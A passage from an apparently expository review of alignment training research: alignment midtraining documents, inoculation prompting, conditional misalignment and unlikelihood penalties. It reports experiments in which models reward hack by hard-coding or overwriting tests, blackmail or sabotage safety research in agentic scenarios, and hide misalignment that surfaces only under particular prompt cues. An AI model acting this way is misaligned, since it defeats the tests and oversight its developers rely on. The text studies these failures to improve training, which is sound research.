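A commercial model goes through a lot of training after a stage like this. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Haiku trained on the "never" documents still hacked less after reinforcement learning for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but fine-tuning on example conversations removed the benefit. They suggest this is because reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses, which already reflect the documents, while fine-tuning uses responses from outside the model. Either kind of training brought the "always" model's rate of overwriting tests back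 to about zero.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a larger test of the Tice documents. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on 230,000 of the aligned documents and another copy on 230,000 of the misaligned ones. They then gave those two models and an unmodified one the same reasoning training, mostly on mathematics and code, with no safety training.

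On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were narrower than among the smaller models, and the damage from the misaligned documents tended to disappear during the reasoning training. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on most of the chat tests, but the aligned one did better on a blackmail scenario and the misaligned one did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. On average across tasks in which the models acted as agents, no two of the three differed significantly.

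Models trained on either kind of document did at least as well on every chat test as models trained without them. OpenAI hypothesises that text about alignment makes the subject more salient, whichever choice the AI in the text makes, and that the model then learns good behaviour more efficiently from reinforcement learning. If so, the verdict in a document matters little far from the situations it describes. That fits with the other results, because Hu and colleagues tested the very behaviour their documents were about, and OpenAI also found that the verdict mattered on questions close to the documents.

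Kutasov and colleagues got a better result when they trained Haiku-class models on documents about the constitution and then used reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The models kept their advantage throughout. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Anthropic's later training rewarded the conduct that the documents described, whereas OpenAI's rewarded right answers regardless of that conduct. The models and documents also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

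Later training can also work against the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a trading company in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to jobs, either by a charter of fair rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut that rate to 13%.

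The collapse is less surprising given that those 164 examples were the only ones that showed which policy to follow. But a real training set could easily contain a few hundred such examples, so a developer who has written thousands of documents about an assistant that always chooses long encryption keys should still search the fine-tuning data for examples of choosing short ones. Asking the model about its policy would not reveal the problem, since the dispatcher still described and endorsed the charter about as readily after it had switched to choosing the cheapest crew.

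### Cases close to the test, or reasons

If fine-tuning ultimately determines how a model behaves, the developer also needs to know what data to use for it. Kutasov and colleagues compared several datasets using tests that give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical way 22% of the time.

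| Further training | Took the bait |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with the bait refused (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| A larger set of those (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The advice, without its final rewrite | 19% |

Training on around 10,000 examples of correct behaviour, in situations very like the test, had surprisingly little effect. To get better answers, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect rules even when arguing against them. They removed those instructions before training the model on the answers, so it learned to reason this way without being told to.

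The advice data resembled the test even less. In it, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only talks it through, so the model describes good conduct but never has to act. One user, responsible for the security of a power grid, asks whether automated defences should have more freedom to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why people who know the grid should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

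The data in the last row of the table has the same subject and format. The only difference is that Claude doesn't rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and nearly all of the benefit disappears. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the answers matter more than the actions. That is a fair reading, but a rewrite guided by the constitution can also change an answer's thoroughness, its tone and the advice itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

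Naming the bad option did no obvious harm here either. In a sample answer from the better data, the model considers altering performance records and explains that this would be falsification. After training on advice, a model in the blackmail scenario listed blackmail as its first option and then argued against it at length. A check that only searched for the word "blackmail" would have wrongly flagged this model.

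Training on cases close to the test also had the drawback of raising the test score without improving results on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour. Of the models compared, the one trained on advice did best on that audit. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases close to the test, but not Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Training on the data that most resembles a test therefore makes the test less useful to the developer.

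Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, more carefully separated the effect of giving reasons from the effect of adding detail. They wrote three versions of a specification with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third split the rules into enough subrules to match the second's length. They then trained two open Qwen models on equal amounts of text about each version, followed by equal amounts of example conversations.

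Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour. They differed most clearly in how often a model twisted its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This is the best evidence that reasons matter in their own right, although it concerns one kind of error in two related models.

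### Which difference from a warning label matters

A warning label such as "DO NOT USE" differs from the successful documents in several ways besides lacking reasons. Those documents avoid demonstrating the bad behaviour, make a claim about an AI or the model itself, usually state what it does instead, and are used in very large numbers. Few experiments have varied these features one at a time.

No study of conduct documents compared a set that contained the bad behaviour with an otherwise identical set that only described it. Researchers have instead tested whether descriptions work without examples of good behaviour, and they work rather poorly. In the dispatcher experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. Adding documents about the charter raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and raised a smaller Gemma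 model's rate from 26% to 37%. When Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with descriptions, both models improved less.

Their second experiment is closer to the encryption case. They wrote documents about a fictional Python 4, with rules such as ending every line in two semicolons, and then fine-tuned on code that followed only half of the rules. The models became less likely to follow the other half as fine-tuning went on. Li and colleagues likewise found that documents and example conversations worked much better together than either did alone. The combination reduced harmful actions by an AI facing replacement from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. So it would be sensible to accompany any description of careful key generation with code that generates a 2048-bit key.

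The closest evidence on whether the text has to be about the model itself comes from *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), though the training text was reactions rather than descriptions of conduct. Wu, Li and colleagues trained models on brief responses to everyday events, each written from a belief about oneself, such as being incapable. They measured how much more often the models chose answers that expressed this belief on other kinds of question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone named Sam, 13.8 when they were entries in the model's own thought record, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The order was the same in two other models.

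The thought record was also the model's own, yet it had less effect than Sam's thoughts. Wu and colleagues therefore think the replies had a larger effect because the model produced them as its own answers, not because they were in the first person. It is still unclear whether a description works better when it is about the model, but text about somebody else can evidently have an effect. Tice and colleagues' documents were about AIs in general, and they worked on questions put to "an AI". The worksheet framing preserved at least half of the effect in all three models, which suggests that relabelling a bad example is unlikely to make it harmless. A model may not fully take a text to be about itself even when the text names it. After training on the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues' models gave different answers about what Claude believes and about what "you" believe.

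No experiment has isolated the effect of stating the wanted conduct alongside a prohibition. Hu and colleagues always paired "never reward hacks" with the claim that Claude fulfils the user's intent, and every document from Tice and colleagues described the action taken as well as the one refused. There is some reason to expect the stated alternative to matter, because minimizing the loss on "never use 1024 bits" does not directly raise the probability of "2048". Deleting the alternative from half of a document set would be an easy way to test this.

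Several teams varied the volume of documents, with mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues found that blackmail kept falling as they increased the constitution documents to 350 million tokens, although their smaller sets were not exact subsets of the larger ones. With a large set that emphasised fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Hu and colleagues saw most of the change in the first 59 million tokens. Baines and colleagues varied the volume from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and found that the mixture of fine-tuning examples mattered more than the quantity of documents. Nobody has compared warning labels with a matched set of descriptions at anything like this scale, so volume could account for part of the difference between them.

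Training on large volumes of documents also has side effects. Hu and colleagues' models wrote correct Python less often afterward, and Tice and colleagues' models lost an average of two to four points across seven tests of general ability. Before generating hundreds of millions of tokens, a developer might try the few million tokens of well-reasoned advice that helped Claude Sonnet 4 so much.

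## Requesting the behaviour in the training prompt

In the dispatcher experiment, a small number of bad fine-tuning examples undid most of what the model had learned from the documents. A developer can't always remove such examples, because they may be unlabelled or may also teach something useful. Inoculation prompting keeps the examples and adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The developer removes the instruction when the model goes into use. The model often shows much less of the behaviour than it would after ordinary training on the same examples. But part of the reduction can come from the model learning to associate the behaviour with the training prompt, and similar prompts can bring it back.

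### How asking for a behaviour can suppress it

Suppose a developer has several thousand coding answers that teach good Python but often create 1024-bit keys. The developer adds an instruction such as "use an encryption key that is too short to be safe" to every training prompt, then runs ordinary SFT with the prompt masked. When users later ask for a key, their prompts don't include that instruction.

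Two teams published the method in October 2025, both under the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) put it in the user's message, because early trials suggested that this preserved more of the model's capability. The NAT experiment similarly asked for an incorrect solution in the prompt of every failed attempt. That method requires knowing which attempts failed, whereas an inoculation prompt can be added to every example.

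If the training prompt asks for a short key, an answer that uses a 1024-bit key follows the prompt. The model probably gave "1024" a high probability already, and because cross-entropy pushes a token's logit up by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, the push is small. Most people would instinctively write the opposite instruction, such as "never use a 1024-bit key". The same answer would then show the model ignoring its prompt, and the update would make that more likely.

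Extending the earlier toy example shows the difference. The bad output's logit is still the sum of a shared weight and a weight specific to the context, but the training prompt now changes how likely the bad output is before training. Training on the bad output continues until its probability under that prompt reaches 0.95.

| Training prompt | Bad output under that prompt, before training | Bad output after a plain request, once training ends |
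|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 0.119 | 0.950 |
| A prohibition | 0.020 | 0.805 |
| An irrelevant sentence | 0.119 | 0.616 |
| A request for the bad output | 0.900 | 0.164 |

The irrelevant sentence helps somewhat, because half of what the model learns is tied to words that users never type. The request helps much more, because the model starts close to the target. The prohibition does worse than the irrelevant sentence, because training first has to overcome it. These invented figures depend on the shared weight taking half of every update, and real models may share much more or much less. In every row with a training prompt, the bad output still has a probability of 0.95 whenever that prompt is present again.

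Tan and colleagues tested whether the prompt works through what the model already expects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capital letters when it was "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish under one of the two names. "You are Bob" limited the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect in the expected direction. In a similar experiment with German, the name didn't work when they skipped the training stage that gave it a meaning.

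The original theory of Wichers's team was that a matching instruction keeps the model obedient. In a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, the team's forum post, one member suggests a slightly different mechanism, in which the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen a cheating character. On that view, the best prompt would ask for worse behaviour than the data contain.

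### Separating two habits in the same data

Tan and colleagues' simplest experiment used maths problems with answers in capitalised Spanish. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. No training example showed one trait without the other, so the instruction determined which trait spread to unrelated questions.

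The separation was imperfect. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also reduced its use of capitals. Qwen2.5-7B, after the same treatment, answered in capitalised English 35% of the time under one neutral prompt and 75% of the time when the prompt also said "Be concise".

Tan and colleagues ran a more serious test, on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking, and on odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, and the same sentence also reduced it in GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B.

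However, when tested without this prompt, the inoculated models still wrote insecure code, hacked in low-stakes tasks and professed odd tastes, as they had in the training data. The prompt had asked for malice, and it mainly stopped malice from spreading. To stop a model from producing weak keys, a developer would need a prompt that asks for weak keys.

Tan and colleagues also checked that the content of the prompt mattered. Telling the model that its code often contained a subtle error worked, but a similarly worded placebo saying only that users often ask for code did not. Small differences between relevant prompts mattered too. "You are malicious" brought emergent misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil" had much less effect.

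The instruction doesn't have to identify the bad examples. In another experiment, a model was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a special string in the user's prompt and 6,000 secure examples without it, and learned to become misaligned when the string appeared. Tan and colleagues largely prevented this by telling the model in every training example that it was evil only if the prompt contained "an unusual token", without naming the string. Saying only that the model was evil was much less effective.

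One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the prompt must request the behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to love owls. The trained model named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Adding "You hate owls" to the training prompt prevented the increase as well as "You love owls" did, but "You love birds" did not. Naming the owl evidently mattered more than the attitude toward it. If that were true in general, a prohibition that named the behaviour might also inoculate. But a liking for owls transmitted through lists of numbers is an unusual case, and the result may depend on how the model represents the word "owls".

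### Choosing the instruction

Wichers and colleagues focused on whether a model can keep the useful part of flawed data. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2-7B on coding answers that all hard-coded the result of a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the trained model solved more problems properly than it had before training. They think it still learned syntax and how to follow instructions from those answers.

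They also tried the more obvious approach of training on the flawed data unchanged and adding a good instruction at test time, such as a request for a general solution. In the coding experiment, this worked less well than every inoculation prompt that asked for the cheat during training.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. The table shows how well this measurement predicted each candidate's success as an inoculation prompt.

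| Model | Useful lesson in the data | Unwanted lesson | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Solving coding problems | Hard-coding test results | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2B | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with users' wrong answers | 0.57 |
| Qwen2-7B | Writing persuasive replies | Writing toxic replies | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | Rating restaurant reviews | Rating reviews higher if they mention ambiance | 0.90 |

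The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, is about 80% for the restaurant reviews but only about a third in the top two rows, so the check is a rough guide. It seems most useful for ruling prompts out. In the divisor task, every instruction that brought out no extra agreement also failed to inoculate, but three that brought out a lot of agreement didn't work well either.

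Wording caused some of these surprises. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy in the divisor task, but it was much less effective when "Behave" was changed to "Respond". Few developers would have guessed that from reading the two sentences, so a developer has to try several prompts in training runs.

The check can also miss prompts that work. An example of a hard-coded solution didn't make Mixtral cheat before training, but it worked well as an inoculation prompt. None of the prompts made Qwen2-7B cheat either, which had not had instruction training, yet several of them inoculated it. These results fit poorly with the simplest explanation, under which a model should still have plenty to learn from training if the prompt doesn't make the behaviour likely. The model may have learned to follow the instruction early in training and then learned less from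 the rest of the data.

A separate objection to the sycophancy result is that Wichers and colleagues counted how often the model confirmed a wrong answer, and a model can stop doing that without ever giving the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested this on a version of the divisor task rebuilt to rule out shortcuts, and found that inoculation rarely led the model to correct the user. An inoculation prompt can at best keep a bad response from spreading, so the developer still needs data that show the good response.

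Applying an inoculation prompt to clean data did not significantly reduce performance on the main tasks, which matters because developers often can't tell how much of their data is flawed. But training on the Reddit replies with a prompt made the model generally worse at following instructions. Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when asked. Early experiments suggested that the protection weakens over longer training, perhaps because the model gradually comes to interpret the instruction differently.

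### When the reward pays for cheating

Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of the model's own answers score well, and the prompt affects which answers the model tries. Asking for a cheat therefore makes the model find it sooner.

The best-known experiment comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models in coding environments with exploitable tests. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and to reason about harmful goals. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts presenting hacking as acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun to use the method in training Claude. The models still cheated, but to explain the reduction in wider misalignment, MacDiarmid and colleagues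 propose that pretraining links cheating with being a bad AI in general, and that permission interrupts the link.

The two routes conflict directly when a prompt forbids cheating but the training process still rewards it. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, set up this conflict in four open models. The system prompt described three ways to cheat on coding tests and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most training settings, and some became somewhat more misaligned on other tests. This is what one would expect from the loss, because training made each rewarded cheat more likely in a context that contained the prohibition. The model was therefore also learning to disregard the prohibition.

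Golechha and colleagues then compared six versions of the prompt on Olmo-7B, ranging from a ban on hacking to a request for it. The model learned to hack under all six, and did so soonest under the prompts that favoured hacking. They found no clear benefit from inoculation, and the outright request led to the highest average misalignment, contrary to Anthropic's result. The experiment is too weak to show that inoculation fails, because they trained only one model per prompt, misalignment was low on most of the tests, and the error bars were wide.

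*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and ran each condition five times. Without inoculation, misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. When the prompt described hacking as aligned behaviour in this setting, the models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment stayed close to that of models that never learned to. So the benefit extends beyond Anthropic's models, even if it doesn't appear in every open one.

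These results are less encouraging for a developer who wants to stop the cheating itself. Permission in the prompt limits what else the model learns from cheating, but the reward still trains it to cheat in the training environment. Fixing the tests, where possible, removes the cause of the cheating.

### How much any fixed prompt would do

In the extended toy example, even an irrelevant sentence reduced the bad output, because the model partly tied what it learned to that sentence. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) looked for this effect in real models. They call it conditionalization, meaning that a model shows a trait much more strongly when the prompt contains a pattern from training.

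They repeated seven inoculation experiments and added training runs with irrelevant prompts, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. The irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits strongly in one experiment and moderately in four. In the Spanish-and-capitals experiment they unexpectedly helped both traits spread, and the remaining experiment was inconclusive. Even training on insecure code under one neutral system prompt and testing under another significantly reduced emergent misalignment.

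Inoculation prompts also suppressed behaviours they did not mention. When Riché and Warncke trained a model to answer in French and capitals, using one fixed instruction to write in capitals, the French almost disappeared too. A developer who wanted to keep the French would have lost most of the data's value.

Riché and Warncke then reworded the instruction in thousands of ways, so that the model could not tie its learning to a single sentence. In the French experiment, this brought back the French and kept the use of capitals low. In most of the other experiments, it brought back the unwanted trait too, and with insecure code the instruction no longer reduced emergent misalignment. This suggests that much of the original benefit came from the fixed wording. It isn't conclusive, since constant rewording could also make the instruction harder to learn from.

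They identified another way to overestimate the method. If all the data consist of insecure code and the prompt says to write insecure code, the model may already do everything it could learn from the data. The loss is then already low, so training hardly changes the model. This looks like successful inoculation, but the developer could have gotten the same result without training. A useful inoculation prompt has to describe the flaw and leave the useful part of the data for the model to learn.

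The content of an inoculation prompt still matters. Tan and colleagues' placebo did not work, and unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones in Wichers and colleagues' coding experiment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports that prompts requesting the trait worked better than placebos in models with 6.9 billion parameters. A strong request cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, both in an ordinary model and in two that had been pretrained on alignment documents. This is useful because such documents alone did not prevent emergent misalignment in Tice and colleagues' experiments.

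Riché and Warncke conclude that when inoculation works well, it mostly works by acting on the unwanted trait. They could not determine how much conditionalization adds, and the amount seems to vary greatly between experiments. They also used weaker models than Tan and colleagues and only one random seed for each result, so their individual comparisons are uncertain. Evaluations of the method should include a run with an irrelevant prompt of similar length.

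### Cues that bring the behaviour back

If training ties a behaviour to a prompt, a similar prompt should bring the behaviour back. Tan and colleagues saw this when they used the "malicious, evil" prompt to inoculate models against the effects of insecure code, then tested them with other prompts. "You are evil" easily made the models misaligned. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also did so to some degree.

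Dubiński and colleagues studied this pattern and named it conditional misalignment. The model behaves well on standard tests, but when a prompt contains cues from the training data, it misbehaves in ways that go beyond what it learned. With the same code data and inoculation prompt, they found misalignment under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Misalignment rates reached 31% under some prompts. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code showed this effect under the harmless prompts.

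In their most striking case, Dubiński and colleagues used 90 question-and-answer pairs that matched details of Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions and the test questions all required the same unusual answer format. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, nine of the ten rarely or never gave that name. With the inoculation prompt restored, those nine gave it nearly 100% of the time, far more often than the models trained without inoculation.

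A prohibition also worked as a cue. Under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the inoculated models again identified as Hitler at substantial rates. The word "never" reverses the meaning of the instruction, but the rest of the sentence still resembles the training prompt. The first toy example suggested the same failure for a user who types "never write 1024-bit keys". A developer who adds a prohibition at deployment as an extra safeguard could therefore make an inoculated model worse.

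It's hard to say how common this is. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, even though they differed only in random seed. A second inoculation prompt, which asked for answers that a well-known twentieth-century person might have given, worked better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. In the 6.9-billion-parameter models, some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time.

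The same weakness appears when models are trained on insecure code with an educational framing. This framing had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment, and Tan and colleagues regard it as a form of inoculation. When Dubiński and colleagues put the standard test questions into a similar classroom framing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, compared with almost never under the ordinary wording. GPT-4o gave them only 0.3% of the time.

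Other common remedies can hide misalignment similarly. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With a system prompt that asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. It was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

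Training on good conversations after the insecure code lowered the rate more than training on them alongside it. After 10,000 such conversations, the rate under the coding prompt had fallen to 0.41%, which is a large improvement but still above the original model's rate of zero.

### Whether the model's own answers reduce the problem

Anthropic's positive result came from training a model on its own answers, and Dubiński and colleagues tested whether this was why inoculation had worked better there. They built a dataset of 6,000 trivia questions with confidently wrong answers, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and honest help with everything else. They trained one version of GPT-4.1 on answers that GPT-4.1 had written under that prompt, and another on answers from Qwen3-32B. Because a model learns almost nothing from copying itself, they discarded every answer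 containing a word that began with "a".

With the inoculation prompt present at test time, the model trained on its own answers (on-policy data) was misaligned 11.6% of the time, and the one trained on Qwen's answers 21.6%. The first model showed no misalignment with a similar but harmless prompt or with one that told it to give correct answers. On-policy data therefore roughly halved the effect of the inoculation prompt and removed the effect of the other two. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved substantially with on-policy data, but Qwen3-32B did not.

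Anthropic's own work supports this. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues also took finished episodes of cheating, rewrote the prompts to allow the cheating, and fine-tuned models on the result. The models remained misaligned, especially in tests where they acted as agents. A plausible reason is that the model might not have written the same answers under the new prompts, so those prompts account for less of what it wrote.

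Anthropic's models also reasoned before they answered, and their training included that reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of such reasoning by training DeepSeek-V3.1 on trivia answers from Qwen3-32B. Under the inoculation prompt, misalignment was 18.4% when Qwen had answered without reasoning, and 3.1% when Qwen had reasoned first and DeepSeek trained on both the reasoning and the answer. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning adds to the inoculation by stating a harmless motive, such as the user wanting a wrong answer.

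But the rate fell to 6.3% even when they removed the reasoning and trained only on the answers that followed it. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the reasoning, perhaps a difference in the answers' content or format. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, so it is still uncertain how strongly these cues affect models trained as Anthropic's were.

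### Putting the permission in documents

An inoculation prompt only works if the developer controls the prompts during the training that teaches the bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents beforehand could have the same effect. They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on these documents and then ran the same kind of reinforcement learning as in their prompt experiment.

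The model seemed to accept the claim. It spoke well of reward hacking, held to that view in debates and under hostile prompts, and judged its own cheating more favourably than the original model did. Yet after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On Jose and Stastny's combined score, the four runs with documents ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without documents or an inoculation prompt ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Before reinforcement learning, the documents had already made the model somewhat more misaligned on a test about disrupting a monitoring system, but the difference between the two groups of runs remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

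Jose and Stastny think that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. To test whether documents can create one, they wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat does not normally affect how the model reasons about ethics, but after training on these documents and then learning to cheat, the model appealed to consequences much more often. The link between cheating and being a bad AI presumably comes from pretraining on far more text, and 200 million tokens may be too few to break it.

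Riché and Warncke's work suggests a further explanation. A developer can remove a prompt before testing, and the model may then show less of the bad behaviour. The developer can't remove documents the model has already trained on. Jose and Stastny's comparison does not distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that making a behaviour likely in advance is not enough, because the documents also led the model to start cheating sooner.

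The result comes from one model, one set of coding problems and one style of document, and Jose and Stastny updated only a small set of added weights. Documents about the specific hacks, or training on the scale that Anthropic uses for Claude's constitution, might work better. Until someone shows that they do, a developer who expects a model to learn a bad behaviour later shouldn't count on documents that excuse it. The model's own statements wouldn't reliably show whether the documents had worked, since the model in this experiment endorsed the excuse and still became more misaligned.

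## Penalising unwanted outputs directly

An inoculation prompt leaves the bad example in the data and is meant to limit what the model learns from it. A penalty reverses the update, so that training on "1024" makes "1024" less likely. Researchers call this a negative gradient. A penalty does not specify which outputs should gain the probability it removes, and its effect depends heavily on which ones do.

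### Two basic penalties

The simplest penalty is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the cross-entropy loss on the bad output, −log p. This is the same as minimising log p, and it reverses each change that minimising cross-entropy would make to the logits. The bad output's logit falls by the learning rate times 1 − p, and each other output's logit rises by the learning rate times that output's own probability.

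Training that minimises log p, where p is the probability of the unwanted output, never reaches a minimum because log p has no lower bound. The gradient with respect to the output's logit is 1 − p, which is 0.99 when p is 0.01 and almost 1 when p is one in a million. At that point, lowering the logit by another 1 would divide the probability by about 2.7, which no user would notice. In a real network, the same step would also change weights that other outputs depend on.

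Unlikelihood training minimises −log(1 − p) instead, which falls to zero as p does. The derivative of log p with respect to p is 1/p, and that of −log(1 − p) is 1/(1 − p), so the logit gradients of unlikelihood are p/(1 − p) times those of gradient ascent. The push of 1 − p therefore becomes a push of p, as in the first toy example.

The two penalties are equally strong when the bad output has a probability of 0.5. Unlikelihood is nine times as strong as the other penalty at a probability of 0.9, and about a hundredth as strong at 0.01. It therefore fades once it has worked, but it also does little about a behaviour that was rare to begin with. That is acceptable for clumsy phrasing, but less so for a weak encryption key, which can do harm even if the model writes one only occasionally.

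### Early uses: repetition, contradiction and negation

The first results with unlikelihood training date from 2019 to 2021 and come from models far smaller than today's, but they still show what the method needs to work.

Welleck and colleagues found that when a language model always chose the most likely next word, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Their two penalties, applied first to human-written text and then to the model's own continuations, cut this to 5.8%, while perplexity rose only from 25.64 to 26.72. The second stage took 1,500 updates, and on GPT-2 a similar stage alone cut repeats from 50.6% to 4.2%. Unlikelihood training suits repetition unusually well because a program can find every instance, and because the model repeated itself often enough for the penalty to produce large updates.

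Contradictions are harder to find, so Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, relied on human labels. They trained a chat model normally on replies that fitted an earlier statement and applied unlikelihood to every word of replies that contradicted it. One task used pairs of sentences and another used whole conversations. The table shows the perplexity of each kind of reply. A higher number means the model gave it a lower probability.

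| Kind of text | Sentence pairs, before | Sentence pairs, after | Conversations, before | Conversations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory reply | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Reply that follows from the same fact | 17.5 | 26.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| Neutral reply | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary chat | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.8 |

After the penalty, the model rated a neutral sentence above a contradictory one 78% of the time, up from 18%. The penalty also made some good replies less likely in the sentence-pair task, possibly because they shared words with the penalised ones. This side effect didn't occur in the conversations, so it isn't inevitable, but the effect on contradictions was also much weaker there.

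Li and colleagues also give an example in which the same sentence is good or bad depending on what came before it. After a speaker said they did not like running, the perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9. After the speaker said they did, it fell from 26.2 to 3.1. So the model had learned to take account of the context rather than simply avoid the phrase. A developer who wants a model to write 1024-bit keys only when testing a legacy system would similarly need to penalise that line in ordinary requests and train on it normally in legitimate ones.

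Of these studies, *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) is the closest to the problem of written prohibitions. It used BERT, a model that fills in missing words. BERT tended to ignore "not", and completed both "iOS is developed by" and "iOS is not developed by" with "Apple". The researchers automatically negated sentences from Wikipedia and penalised the word that the negation had made false. The "not" therefore reversed the sign of the update, which "never" does not do in a prohibition trained with cross-entropy.

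Across four sets of negated facts, the average error rate of BERT's top prediction fell from 9.0% to 3.9%, while its accuracy on the original facts hardly changed. The error rate also fell by one percentage point in a control model trained without the penalty. Hosseini and colleagues had to place the original sentence before the negated one, to indicate what was false, and add a second loss that kept the model's other predictions near their original values. Without the original sentence, the model did poorly on both original and negated facts. The benefit was also fragile. After fine-tuning on a small reasoning dataset, the penalised model scored nine points higher than ordinary BERT on questions with negation, but the advantage was under two points after fine-tuning on two much larger datasets.

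### Where the removed probability goes

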